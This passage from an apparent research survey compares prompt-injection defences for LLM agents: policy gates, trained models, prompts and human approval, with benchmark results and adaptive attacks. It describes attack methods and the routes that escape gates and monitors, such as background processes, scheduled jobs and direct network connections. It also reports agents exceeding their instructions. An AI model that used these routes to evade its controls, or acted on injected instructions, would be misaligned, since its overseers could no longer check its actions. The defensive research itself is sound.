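On τ²-bench, agents without a gate executed at least 33 calls that the rules forbid. With the gate they executed none, but that follows from the design, since the same rules define what counts as a violation. The agents completed 72.7 percent of tasks without the gate and 68.9 percent when it reported only that a call had not run. When it also gave the reason and a hint, they completed 70.9 percent, and the gap from 72.7 percent could be due to chance. Adding the reason and hint raised the number of denied actions that agents later carried out properly from 34 to 48.

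The largest group of stopped calls, 572 of 1,702, involved problems with ownership or consent. Of these, 338 lacked the customer's confirmation and 268 involved something the customer didn't own. Some calls had both problems.

A language model also judged each run against the full written policy. It flagged 9.7 percent of runs without the gate and 6.5 percent of runs with the gate and its explanations. Every call in the gated runs had passed the rules, so each flag there reflects either a gap in the rules and their evidence or a mistake by the judge. Sankar and colleagues checked the flagged runs and found both.

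The second benchmark, DTap, tests agents against attacks in simulated workplaces. Besides indirect injections, it includes direct attacks, which put the malicious instruction in the agent's prompt.

| | No gate | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The agents were allowed to read records but not to change anything, so these figures mostly measure the effect of a ban on changes. In travel, finance and law, the agents completed no ordinary tasks. About half of the lost tasks were medical tasks in which the gate had refused to register the patient.

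Telecom is a fairer test because its tasks rarely require changes. The agents completed about 75 percent of ordinary telecom tasks with or without the gate, and the gate cut the success rate of direct attacks from 55.1 to 2.4 percent. It is unknown how LeanGuard would perform on DTap with rules that allowed legitimate changes.

Across all the settings, 289 attacks still succeeded, but the gate let through no changes in any of them. The harm was in the agent's answer to its user, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis, which a gate on tool calls doesn't check.

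### Putting the rules in the prompt

A developer could give the agent the rules instead of using a gate. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using the same policy, which lets untrusted content inform an agent but not authorise an action.

AIRGuard's gate first translates each tool call into a standard form that records the type of action, its target, its expected effect and the source that prompted it. It then checks whether the user's task or a trusted policy covers the action. For sensitive actions it also estimates the risk, partly from a record of earlier steps, so that reading a password file and then contacting an outside server is rated riskier than either step alone. A low risk estimate isn't enough to authorise an action that the task doesn't cover. Depending on the result, the gate may allow the action, run it in a sandbox, block it or ask the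 user.

The comparison used GPT-5.4-mini on 100 malicious and 50 ordinary tasks from DTap.

| | Attack success | Utility | Over-defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22% | 86% | 0% |
| Policy in the prompt | 17% | 86% | 0% |
| Runtime gate | 4% | 75% | 6% |

With 100 attacks, the drop from 22 to 17 could easily be chance, but the drop to 4 is unlikely to be. The gate lowered utility by 11 points. The over-defence figure understates this loss because it counts only tasks in which a judge model flagged a clear refusal or false accusation. With three other models, the gate lowered utility by between 12 and 18 points.

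The gate reduced utility much less on AgentTrap, where the attacks are hidden in add-on packages of instructions and scripts. Without a defence, 63.7 percent of these attacks succeeded against GPT-5.3-codex. With the gate, 9.9 percent did, and utility stayed at 94 percent. In one case, a script for making slides would have added a hidden note to the user's presentation. The gate blocked it because the task's permissions didn't include running scripts, so it would presumably have blocked a harmless script too. The agent then gave up without making the presentation.

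Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, tested prompts on violations that are harder to spot. In their test set, PolicyGym, every violation uses a permitted tool but breaks a rule about its arguments, the records it touches or the state of the system. For example, an agent might make a transfer above a $500 limit. A gate that checked only tool names would miss all of these violations. They differ from permitted-action attacks because a rule forbids each one.

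Without the policy, Claude Sonnet 5 carried out a forbidden call in 98.5 percent of the 535 violating cases in the main test. With the policy in its prompt, it still did so in 14.77 percent, and it refused 8.79 percent of legitimate requests. In a smaller set of less familiar scenarios, the attack success rate was 13.16 percent.

Shang and colleagues then trained a small guardian model on thousands of simulated tool calls. It reduced attack success to 8.22 percent in the main test and 7.89 percent in the unfamiliar scenarios, and it wrongly blocked 7.48 and 5.92 percent of legitimate tasks. The guardian did better than a prompt but fell far short of what a gate in code can guarantee. The test set contains only cases that coded checks could decide, so the results don't show whether the guardian can handle rules that are hard to code, which would be the main reason to use one. Complete coded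 checks can gate actions without a guardian if they have the information they need before the action.

### Who writes the rules

Rules can come from a developer, from a compiler that reads a policy document, or from a model that writes them for each task. The experiments found mistakes in rules from all three sources.

| Author | Mistake | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, correcting a model's draft (LeanGuard) | A limit on order changes was stricter than the shop's policy | 158 calls failed the rule |
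| Compiler (NOMOS) | Two clauses of the shop's policy never became rules | They accounted for 21 of the 40 remaining violations |
| Compiler, without its final check (NOMOS) | A rule checked the "recipient" of Slack tools that have no such field | 15 of 105 attacks succeeded |
| Model, for each task (Progent) | The policy left the recipient open because the user hadn't named an account | 16 of 288 banking attacks succeeded |

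The last row comes from Yu and colleagues' re-run of Progent, with Gemma-4 as both agent and policy model. All 16 successful attacks were in tasks such as "pay the bill", where the request alone doesn't determine the account. A fixed rule about known recipients stops those attacks however the user phrases the request. But unlike a mistake in a task policy, which affects one task, a mistake in a fixed rule affects every task until somebody corrects it.

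The effect of a missing rule depends on the gate's default. Progent and LeanGuard deny calls that no rule allows, so a missing permit stops legitimate work, and the user is likely to notice. NOMOS allows calls that no rule blocks, so a missing prohibition may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. The Slack rule in the table failed this way. It had nothing to check, so it never blocked a call, but anyone reading the list of rules would have thought the tools were protected. After the compiler's final check repaired the rule, none of the attacks succeeded, but the agent's utility fell from 57.1 to 14.3 percent.

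Writing rules by hand doesn't reliably avoid these problems. For the airline, agents completed 47.6 percent of tasks under the compiled rules and 42.8 percent under a hand-written set. The airline lets customers upgrade the cabin on basic economy flights but not change the flights themselves. Both sets wrongly blocked the upgrades, so comparing them would not have revealed the error.

Testing rules on past agent runs can catch some errors that reading the rules misses. Yu and colleagues replayed their rules over recordings of agents that had worked without a gate, and counted how often each rule would have blocked a call in a successful task. One telecom rule came from a clause that requires staff to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The compiler had reversed the condition, so the rule blocked requests for overdue bills. The rule passed every structural check, but in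 the replay it blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

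## Independent re-tests with open-ended tasks, shell access and adaptive attackers

Most of the figures for CaMeL, FIDES and Progent come from their own developers, who tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark that suits these designs. *AgentDyn* reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. When a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, for instance, the agent can plan both steps, reading the file and sending the money, before it reads anything. A defence that holds the agent to its first plan therefore loses little utility. AgentDojo's emails and web pages also contain few instructions that the agent needs to follow, such as a checkout page's request to log in first, so a defence can ignore every instruction in them with almost no loss of utility.

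AgentDojo's attacks are also static and predate most of these defences. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that such a test measures resistance to a known set of attacks, although people read the result as resistance to attackers in general. Other teams have since tested the same designs on longer tasks, with shell access, and against attackers who revise their text when it fails.

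### Tasks that need a new plan halfway

The *AgentDyn* benchmark, released in February 2026 and revised in May, pairs 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life with attacker goals to make 560 attack cases. The average task takes 7.1 steps across about three applications, roughly twice as many of each as in AgentDojo. Every task requires the agent to replan and includes at least one helpful instruction that the agent has to follow. Attackers can write only where an outsider plausibly could, such as in an advert on a web page.

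In one scenario, the bank responds to a transfer of more than $500 by emailing the user a one-time password and asking for it. If Harlow Paper's invoice triggered this check, the assistant would have to act on a message by opening a new email, finding the code and entering it, and an injected instruction also arrives in a message.

*AgentDyn* tests ten defences. The table shows results for the four that limit what the agent can do, using two of the models tested. Tool Filter, which comes from AgentDojo, chooses the tools before the agent reads any data. DRIFT writes a plan and constraints from the user's request, then has a model judge any later departure from them.

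| Defence | GPT-4o: utility without an attack | GPT-4o: attack success | Gemini 2.5 Pro: utility without an attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the 12 models tested. The program its planner writes for paying a bill has no step for fetching a password, and the agent cannot add one in response to what it reads later. The attack success rate of zero is weak evidence of security, because an attacker has little to exploit when the agent completes no tasks.

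The zero utility score also follows largely from the choice of tasks, since every task needs a step that the request doesn't mention. These results don't show where real office work falls between AgentDojo, where 6 of 97 tasks need such a step, and this benchmark, where all 60 do. A planner that expected the bank to ask for a password could also include a branch for it, as Foerster and colleagues' planner did for cookie banners, but this only helps with surprises that somebody has anticipated.

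Tool Filter fails for a similar reason. It removes the email tool at the start because a purchase doesn't seem to need it, so the agent can't read the password when it arrives. Progent completed 4 of the 60 tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 32 for the undefended agent. Its policy model has to assign permissions over 33 tools on average, and *AgentDyn* attributes Progent's losses to mistakes that build up over a long task until the gate blocks almost every useful tool.

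Different settings may explain some of the differences between tests of Progent. Its released software for this benchmark leaves policy updates off by default, and *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), another re-test on the same tasks, kept that default. A run without updates probably understates what Progent can do on tasks of this kind.

*AgentDyn* also told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because they kept stopping to ask. Progent is designed to have a person approve extra permissions, but this test had no one to do that. DRIFT kept the most utility of the four, but Hao Li led the work on both DRIFT and the benchmark, so that result is not independent.

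With newer models, the benchmark is much better at measuring how much a defence reduces task completion than how well it prevents attacks. The standard attack succeeded against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 0.87 percent of the time. Progent reduced this to 0.19 percent, but also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 71.7 to 16.7 percent. *AgentDyn* acknowledges that its attacks are weak against the latest models. A few attacks adapted to each scenario raised the success rate against Sonnet 4.5 to only 3 percent.

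### Agents that work through a shell

Coding agents usually act through a shell, a text interface that runs the commands they type. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for such agents with 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs and deploying software. The agent types one command at a time inside an isolated container. The researchers wrote 56 attacks and planted them in files, settings, program output and archives. The attacks include instructions to add the attacker's key to the list of people who can log in and to disable the checks that run before a programmer saves a change.

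Across 19 models with no defence, 19.6 percent of the attacks succeeded. More capable models weren't reliably safer. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3 percent of the attacked runs but followed 26.3 percent of the injections, often because it treated the injected instruction as a necessary part of the task.

Nguyen and colleagues then adapted CaMeL and Progent to the shell. Progent normally checks named tools with separate arguments, but a shell agent writes free-form commands. The Progent-style gate therefore checks the programs each command runs and the places it writes to against a list of what the user's task allows. The CaMeL-style gate uses the user's request to set a data-flow policy, freezes that policy before the agent reads anything else, and checks where each command sends data. Both gates replace a forbidden command with a harmless placeholder.

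They tested each gate on 200 combinations of attack and task per model, and compared the results with undefended runs on the same combinations.

| Model | Attack success: no gate | Attack success: CaMeL-style | Attack success: Progent-style | Utility under attack: no gate | Utility under attack: CaMeL-style | Utility under attack: Progent-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 41.5% | 43.5% |
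| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% | not recorded | not recorded | not recorded |

Neither gate produced a measurable reduction for any model. Nine of the ten differences could be due to chance, and the tenth is an increase, from 6.5 to 27.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the Progent-style gate.

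A gate can't insert malicious instructions, so something else must explain the increase. An agent that keeps running into blocked commands may work for longer and read the injected text more often. The rate without the gate may also be misleadingly low. On the full benchmark, a spending limit cut many of Sonnet 4.6's runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading its low rate there as robustness. If the limit also shortened the ungated runs in this comparison, part of the increase is due to ungated agents stopping before they could do any harm.

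The scoring is a bigger problem for the comparison. A judge model read each run and labelled it compromised if the injection had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. An agent that tries to add the attacker's key can therefore count as compromised even if the gate stops the command. A gate acts after the agent has decided, so this measure can miss its main effect. The benchmark has a second score based on evidence such as a changed file, but the results for the gates use the judge's labels. In a sample weighted towards difficult cases, the judge also missed 24 of the 60 runs that people had labelled compromised.

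The choice of attacks may also have put the CaMeL-style gate at a disadvantage. All the defence tests used the same 20 attacks, and none involves data theft, which a data-flow policy is best suited to prevent. This gate also lacks CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model, so the agent still reads every injection itself. The result is therefore evidence about one kind of policy gate for shell commands, but not about separated interpretation.

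Nguyen and colleagues rightly limit their conclusions to these partial versions. But the adaptation will remain hard because many of the attacks change only a line in a project file, for instance to install a version of a library with a known security hole. A coding task usually needs permission to edit files and run programs, so a gate that judges commands by type lets such an attack through. To stop it, the gate would need rules for which lines of which files the task requires changing. The Progent-style gate was too loose to stop these attacks, but it still restricted ordinary work enough to cut GPT-4o-mini's utility from 54 to 17 percent.

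Commercial coding agents also run shell commands, although they add separate tools for jobs such as editing files. The researchers took 456 cases in which an attack had succeeded and repeated them in two of these products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. The attack succeeded again in 102 of them (22.4 percent). As in Cheng and Tsao's test, some of that drop is probably due to chance.

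A more complete version of CaMeL had the opposite problem in *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), which turned three ordinary agent benchmarks into injection tests. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, no attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed no tasks either, while an undefended agent scored 82.2 percent. *Evolution Under Fire* leaves CaMeL out of a second benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, because the available connection would have replaced its core defence. None of these re-tests has yet shown CaMeL protecting a shell agent while still letting it work.

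### Attackers who revise their attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attackers could defeat twelve published defences. All twelve rely on prompts, filters, detectors or the model's own training rather than on isolation or action gates. There is less evidence on whether gates withstand such attackers better.

Narisetty and colleagues, who work at a company that builds security tools for agents, ran a small test of Progent on AgentDojo. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a weak open model, both as the agent and as the model that writes Progent's policies. Their adaptive attack presents the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step to get the policy model to permit it. They used eight user tasks from each of three settings and ran the test three times.

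| Setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average, probably because its polite wording, which might persuade the policy model, gave the agent less reason to act. The researchers acknowledge that the low success rate may therefore be due as much to the weakness of the attack as to the gate. Attacks in the banking tests succeeded so rarely that the rise from 1.9 to 3.7 percent amounts to one or two extra successes per run.

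The Workspace results don't help compare the defences, because the model ignored the injections there even with no defence. Without Workspace, the averages are 38.7, 6.4 and 4.0 percent. Progent also reduced utility under attack from 45.2 to 27.1 percent and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. The team didn't test the most obvious way around a gate, an attack that uses only permitted actions.

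Ma and colleagues ran a much larger test, with ten defences and five models. They had a strong model rewrite each injection over six rounds. After each round they gave it only the number of successful attempts, and they never told it which defence was in use. This attacker adapts by trial and error, without the detailed knowledge that a determined attacker might have.

The revised attacks weakened filters most. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard had stopped every standard attack but let through 28 percent of the revised ones. For DataFilter, which removes suspected instructions from text, the rate rose from 12.6 to 33.4 percent. DRIFT's rate rose from 2.6 to 6.4 percent, probably because it includes a model that looks for instructions that conflict with the user's task. Of the five defences that had kept the standard attack close to zero, only Progent's rate didn't rise, and it let through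 7.7 percent.

CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but lost the most utility on four of the five models. Rewording an injection doesn't help against CaMeL's policies, because they check where a value came from, not how the text is phrased. This protection depends on having the right policies. Ma and colleagues also report good results for ROPE, which checks the origin of sensitive arguments, but Ma is also ROPE's lead author.

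The gap between filters and gates was widest for requests that leave even the choice of action to the content, such as "do everything on my to-do list". On these, 54.2 percent of the revised attacks succeeded against PIGuard, while no more than 11 percent succeeded against Progent, DRIFT or ROPE. This is partly because Progent and DRIFT often allow only reading on such tasks, since the request specifies no action that would change anything. They then block both injected payments and real payments on the to-do list.

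AgentDojo contains few tasks like this, which helps explain why Progent lost at most 7 points of utility in these tests but 47 points with GPT-4o on *AgentDyn*.

Wang and colleagues combined adaptive attacks with harder tasks. Their software analyzes how an agent completes a task, finds text that an outsider could have written, inserts an attack there and revises it for up to 12 rounds. The table shows results for AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent.

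| Defence | Attack success | Utility without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 82.5% |
| PromptArmor | 35.4% | 78.0% |
| DRIFT | 22.9% | 70.5% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 33.7% |

DRIFT's attack success rate in this test is several times its rate in Ma and colleagues' test, but the measure may exaggerate the difference. An attack counts as successful once the agent requests the malicious tool call, even if the call never runs, so the count may include calls that DRIFT would have stopped. CaMeL's rate of zero is also less certain than it looks, because technical limits in the test affected whether the attack text reached it. Even without that problem, zero successes in about 50 attacks would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6 percent.

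On AppWorld, attacks that altered an action the agent already planned to take, for example by changing a payment amount, succeeded more often than attacks that added a new action. The mix of attacks tested there resembles the Harlow Paper invoice more closely than AgentDojo's standard attack does, because the standard attack mostly adds actions.

Even so, they exclude cases where a supplier inflates its own bill, because a supplier has the authority to state what it is owed. That is a reasonable definition of prompt injection, but it leaves out attacks like this one that work through permitted actions, so they remain untested.

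### Training the model instead of limiting it

In the shell tests, training the model and changing its prompt both worked better than the gates. Nguyen and colleagues compared ordinary Llama with Meta-SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama trained to follow the user and ignore instructions in other text, on 400 combinations of attack and task. Training reduced attack success from 25.8 to 11.5 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model (a 55 percent reduction) and from 29.6 to 7.8 percent in the 70-billion-parameter model (74 percent). Neither difference is plausibly due to chance.

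The most effective single measure that Nguyen and colleagues tested was a prompt that put the user's task in brackets, told the agent to follow only what was inside them, and repeated the rule after every command. Across five small and mid-sized models, attack success fell from 58.2 to 14.3 percent. Agents were especially vulnerable on the tasks tested, so the absolute reduction on ordinary tasks would probably be smaller. For four of the models, the tests with the prompt also covered only seven of the ten tasks. Utility rose by 42 points for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite but fell by 17 for Gemma-3-12B, so developers would have to test the prompt on each model they use.

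The comparison favours training and prompts because they change what the agent tries to do, so they get full credit under the judge's labels, while a gate may get none for a command it blocks. But they also have a real advantage in a shell, since a model that ignores an injection doesn't need anyone to translate commands into rules. They also handle unexpected situations better. On *AgentDyn*, the larger Meta-SecAlign model completed 55 percent of the ordinary tasks, more than any of the four designs in the table. Its attack success rate was 9 percent, compared with 1.9 percent on AgentDojo.

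The advantage may not hold against an adaptive attacker. Meta-SecAlign was one of the twelve defences tested in *The Attacker Moves Second*, where attacks on it succeeded 96 percent of the time. More recent commercial models also do much worse against adaptive attacks. Wang and colleagues tested agents without a defence, and more than 20 percent of attacks succeeded even against each of GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, which were among the most resistant.

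Attackers succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. A gate in code that forbids payments to unlisted accounts returns the same result however many times an attacker tries.

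Training reduces how often an agent tries something harmful, and a gate limits what happens when it does, so there is a good case for using both. A gate is most useful when its owner can state the rule exactly, as with a list of supplier accounts. For a coding agent, the re-tests so far give better evidence for training and careful prompts than for gates.

### Actions that never reach the gate

The theorems about policy gates assume that the gate decides on every action. AgentDojo can't test this because its agents can act only by calling simulated tools. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) examines the assumption directly. It lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can have an effect, and eight arrangements of controls, such as a gateway in front of the tools, a check inside the agent's own software, or a monitor in the operating system's kernel.

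Five of the 15 routes escape every arrangement that doesn't reach down to the kernel:

- A tool inside the agent's software opens a file or a network connection directly.
- The agent's code contacts another program on the same computer, which then acts for it.
- The agent gives a job to a scheduler, which runs it later.
- A command leaves a process running in the background after the checked call has ended.
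- A tool server sends a request back to the agent.

Toyoda and colleagues classify CaMeL, FIDES and Progent as checks inside the agent's software, based on the systems' documentation rather than a test. By their analysis, a check in that position covers 5 of the 15 routes, and whether it covers a sixth depends on how the developer sets up the system. Adding a gateway in front of the tools gives the controls more information about each call but doesn't close any of the five routes in the list.

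The tests of the analysis used 15 scripted actions and real agent software, but no language model. A sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, for comparison with each control's own log. Together, a permission check inside the agent's software and a gateway detected all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and connecting to the network, took effect without any check. The tests covered only four of the 15 routes, so the claims about the other 11 are based on reasoning about the designs.

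A kernel monitor could in principle cover at least 13 of the routes. ActPlane, the one tested, checked 7 of the 15 actions and missed all the tool calls because it monitors only certain kinds of event. A kernel monitor also can detect file names and network addresses but not the purpose of an action. It could detect that a program had connected to the firm's bank, but not whether the payment was going to Harlow Paper or to the attacker.

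The Command Gate theorem is still correct, but it applies only to actions that pass through σ. An invoice assistant whose only tools search the inbox, read attachments and make transfers can meet that condition, but a shell would open routes around the gate. One attack in *INFUSE* tries to make the agent schedule a job that runs the attacker's script every minute. A gate could block the command that creates the job, but if the rules allow that command, the script's later actions won't pass through the gate. The fence theorem has the same limit, since withdrawing the messaging tool doesn't stop a background process that can open its own connection.

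Blocking a route may be easier than checking it. When Toyoda and colleagues blocked all network traffic that didn't go through the gateway, both direct connections in their test failed. The block didn't affect file writes, which would need a separate restriction.

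## When a person must approve the action

A gate can hold an action until a person approves it. Some gates, such as Progent and the evidence gate by Zhang and colleagues, do this when their rules don't settle whether to allow the action.

Other gates require a person's approval when an action is severe enough, or when the agent has read untrusted input. For the invoice assistant, a severity rule might send every payment above £2,000 to the office manager, which would miss a fraudulent payment of £1,900. A rule about untrusted input would catch that payment, but it would also interrupt the office manager for every honest invoice, because the assistant can't pay an invoice without reading it.

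These rules all depend on the person noticing what is wrong with the request. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) compared policy gates with human approval in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*. They implemented the gates in code and tested them with two real language models, but only simulated the human reviewer.

### Four gates and 33 attacks

The test environment has 13 tasks and 12 tools, including tools for sending email, writing files and changing the settings of industrial equipment. A separate scoring program compares every executed action with what the user's request authorises.

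Aljumaily and colleagues first ran 33 harmful tool calls through four gates, with no language model involved.

| Gate | What it checks | Harmful calls admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Whether the task needs this tool | 27 of 33 |
| Simple argument checks | Also the call's arguments, such as recipients and file paths | 18 of 33 |
| Hardened argument checks | The same, with protection against disguised arguments | 6 of 33 |
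| Task-bound permissions | Whether the task authorises this particular action, and whether confidential data would leave | 1 of 33 |

The disguises explain the gap between the two kinds of argument check. For example, a simple check that an address ends in "harlowpaper.com" would accept "notharlowpaper.com". An attacker can also add an address to a list of recipients.

The strongest gate's result is partly due to the test's design, because the gate's permissions match the list that the scoring program uses. A company would have to write that list itself and would probably make mistakes like those in the NOMOS and LeanGuard rules.

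### The same gates with real models

The second part used two small open models as the agent, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each model faced 156 attack episodes per defence. The table separates the actions the model proposed from those the system carried out.

| Defence | 1.5B: attacker's call proposed | 1.5B: attack carried out | 7B: attacker's call proposed | 7B: attack carried out |
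|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Tool list | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 67% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Task-bound permissions | 64% | 1.3% | 84% | 7.7% |
| Marked text and a detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The hardened checks did no better than the simple ones here because the models didn't disguise their arguments. The hardened checks would do better against an attacker who tries many disguises.

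The 14 attacks that got past the strongest gate, 2 with the smaller model and 12 with the larger, all came from one task. The user wanted a status report on a pressure reading, and the injection made the agent write a false one. The gate allowed this permitted-action attack because the task required writing a report. If the larger model's episodes were spread evenly across tasks, each task had 12, so the model wrote the false report every time. Its 7.7 percent attack success rate therefore mostly reflects that one task in 13 was of this kind, and a test with a larger share of such tasks would give a higher rate.

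The strongest gate didn't reduce the share of ordinary tasks that either model completed. The larger model completed 99 percent with or without the gate. The smaller model improved from 50 to 71 percent because the gate blocked unauthorised calls that the model made by mistake.

In the defence in the last row of the table, software marks the untrusted text in the model's input, and the same model, prompted as a detector, looks for injections. With the larger model, this defence stopped every attack, including the false reports that the gate let through. But the attacks were static, and none was written to fool the detector.

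### A simulated reviewer

False reports are the kind of problem that a person might catch when a rule can't. To estimate how much this would help, Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who catches a harmful request with probability

h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ.

The 0.9 is the detection rate of a fresh reviewer. L is the average number of approval requests per ordinary task, so the middle term represents fatigue from routine work. The last term represents pressure from repeated requests, where k counts the attacker's earlier attempts and the earlier requests in the same episode. The simulated reviewer also wrongly rejects 2 percent of legitimate actions, and all these numbers are assumptions.

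In one simulated design, the reviewer receives 0.57 requests per ordinary task. For the attacker's first request, k is 0 and

h = 0.9 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.57) × 1 ≈ 0.75.

The reviewer at first catches about three in four of the attacker's requests, but the catch rate falls to 36 percent by the eleventh (k = 10, h = 0.36). Five requests are usually enough for the attacker to get at least one approved, since the reviewer has only an 11 percent chance of catching all five if the decisions are independent.

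The simulation scores harm from 0 to 10 by the worst action that runs in each episode. Writing a file scores 3, sending an email 5, and changing an equipment setting 9. The results below are for the worst case, an agent that always obeys the attacker and tries every available attack.

| Design | Episodes with a successful attack | Episodes with a severe action (8 or more) | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
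| No defence | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| Strongest gate | 23% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Strongest gate, with review of severe actions | 23% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Strongest gate, with review also triggered by untrusted input | 9% | 0% | 0.26 |
| Review only, no gate | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |

Review by severity added nothing, because the gate had already blocked every severe action. The remaining actions were low-severity ones, such as false reports, and a person reviewed them only when contact with untrusted input triggered the review. In this design, any action that scores 3 or more needs approval once the agent has read untrusted text. Raising that threshold above 3 removed the whole benefit. A complete failure of the software that tracks untrusted input also removed it, though the gate still kept harm at 0.69.

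Review also reduced harm when the gate's rules were incomplete. When each rule was present only 80 percent of the time, average harm was 1.62 with the gate alone and 0.80 when untrusted input triggered review.

Without a gate, review failed because the agent could keep asking for approval. Severe actions occurred in 92.6 percent of episodes even when the simulated reviewer never tired and caught 90 percent of harmful requests. A reviewer who misses one harmful request in ten will approve at least one of 25 about 93 percent of the time.

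The software can limit this by automatically denying all requests after a set number in one episode. With no gate, severe actions occurred in 17.3 percent of episodes with a limit of one request, 37.4 percent with a limit of two, and 97.8 percent with a limit of eight. With the strongest gate, a limit of one reduced average harm from 0.24 to 0.04.

The limit makes the agent somewhat less useful. With no gate, a limit of one lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 99.5 to 95.4 percent, since some tasks need more than one approval. An attacker could also use up the limit so that the agent can't ask about the real payment. The simulation doesn't cover attacks that aim only to stop the agent from working.

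### What people catch in experiments

There is little evidence about how well people review agents' actions, and most of it is from 2026. The experiment closest to the simulation is in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by Anthropic, which sells a coding agent. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people outside the software industry. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, measured whether people notice that an agent has been compromised, but did not ask them to approve anything.

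| Study | Sample | Task | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | Coding with an agent; one permission prompt shows a clearly dangerous command | 13.6% blocked it |
| Yan | 34 people who approved every action | A simulated day with 18 actions, 7 of them beyond what the user asked for | 59.6% of the 7 blocked |
| Li and colleagues | 303 people | Office, medical and coding tasks with a compromised agent | 8.6 to 25% noticed something odd, depending on the warning |

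Anthropic's testers did far worse than the simulated reviewer, whose detection rate starts at 90 percent. They blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. That relative drop is about as large as the formula's maximum fatigue effect, a 70 percent cut in detection, so on this evidence the formula's main error is its starting rate.

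If the detection rate were 13.6 percent, review triggered by untrusted input could at best lower average harm in the simulation from 0.69 to about 0.60, instead of to 0.26. Without a gate, a limit of one request would give little protection, because people would approve that request 86 percent of the time.

The real rate may be higher, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a dangerous command. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing most permission prompts with an automated check by a guardian model. The guardian model blocked 89 percent of the same commands. People blocked only 6 of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised detection by less than one percentage point.

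Yan's participants probably did better because supervising the agent was their whole task and each request described the action in plain language. The unsafe actions were also cases of the agent going beyond its instructions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, rather than attacks. Of the 34 people, 30 allowed one of the seven unsafe actions, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they found it useful. Excluding that call, participants blocked 68 percent of the unsafe actions. They also rejected about 6 percent of the actions that the task required, three times the rate in the simulation.

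Li and colleagues tested whether people notice when an attacker has manipulated an agent, for instance by hiding a note in a CV so that a recruitment agent favours that candidate. Only 8.6 percent of people noticed anything unusual when the sole warning was a notice at the start. The figure was 20 percent with a reminder beside every answer and 25 percent with an alert that interrupted the work. The paper gives inconsistent group sizes, so the differences between the warnings are less certain than the low rates overall.

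None of these experiments tested review triggered by untrusted input, and together they do not provide a full fatigue curve. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, knew of no measured curve for agent actions in June 2026, and Anthropic's later figures provide only two points on such a curve.

### Approval rates and approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to read requests less carefully as they accumulate. Developers of coding agents often cite high approval rates as a sign of it. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93 percent.

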